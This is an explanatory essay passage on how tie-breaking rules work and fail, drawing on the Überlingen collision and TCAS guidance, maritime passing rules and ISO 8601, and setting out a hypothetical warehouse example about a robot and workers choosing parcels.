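On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing, both equipped with TCAS, were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

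The two systems had given compatible directions, and the manoeuvre could have worked if both crews had followed them. The Boeing's crew descended, but so did the Tupolev's crew, who were following the controller. He repeated his instruction because he didn't know which direction TCAS had given them. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The investigators didn't blame the Tupolev's crew alone. They found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that his employer had let him work at night without enough support. They also found that the international and company guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory, and didn't make it clear enough whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted.

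Crews outside Russia have had the same problem. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. About 100 people were injured when the pilots took evasive action. A tie-breaking rule that favors no nationality can still fail if people give priority to another instruction.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later stated explicitly that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else. A newer version of the software is also better at detecting when the other aircraft isn't following its instruction, so it can reverse its own advice. These changes combine a fixed rule with some adaptation to what the other aircraft does.

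The same conflict could arise on a smaller scale in a warehouse. Suppose a robot and a worker both know to take the parcel with the lower printed number, which is on the right. If a supervisor calls out "Take the left one!" and the worker obeys, the robot will still follow the rule and reach for the wrong parcel. The company has to tell workers whether the supervisor can override the rule, and the robot has to be able to hear or see an override.

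### Where neutral rules come from

Some neutral rules began as one population's custom. In 1840, Trinity House, the British authority responsible for lighthouses, drew up rules under which steamships would keep right, passing with their left sides facing each other. Britain agreed on a wider set of rules with France in 1863, and more than thirty maritime countries had adopted them by the end of 1864, partly because Britain was a major sea power. The British kept left on land, so the passing rule wasn't simply their road habit applied at sea.

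ISO 8601 is also more familiar in some countries than in others. People in China, Japan and Hungary already put the year first, so they have less to learn than Americans or Britons. The standard also starts the week on Monday, as most British calendars do. Sunday 5 April 2026 is the last day of week 14 under ISO 8601, but the first day of a new week on an American calendar.

Even aircraft addresses follow a national pattern, because each country has its own block of numbers. In hexadecimal, Russian addresses begin with 1 and American ones with A. If a Russian and an American aircraft chose the same direction at the same moment, the American one would have to reverse because its address is higher. This is harmless because neither country gains anything by climbing rather than descending. The same pattern would be unfair if the aircraft with the higher address had to wait longest to land.

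A rule can therefore work equally well for everyone who knows it and still be easier for some people to learn. The company could put up a sign telling workers to take the left-hand parcel, which would turn A's habit into a rule. Or it could tell them to take the lower number, with the numbers placed at random. Suppose 80% of workers follow the rule, the rest follow their habits, and the robot always obeys it:

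| Published rule | Partners from A | Partners from B | All partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left-hand parcel | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Take the lower number | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Once most people follow the rule, its origin has little effect on the match rate and more effect on who has to change. With the sign, 70% of the reaches B's workers would make by habit are on the wrong side, compared with 20% for A's workers. With the numbers, everyone has to look before reaching.
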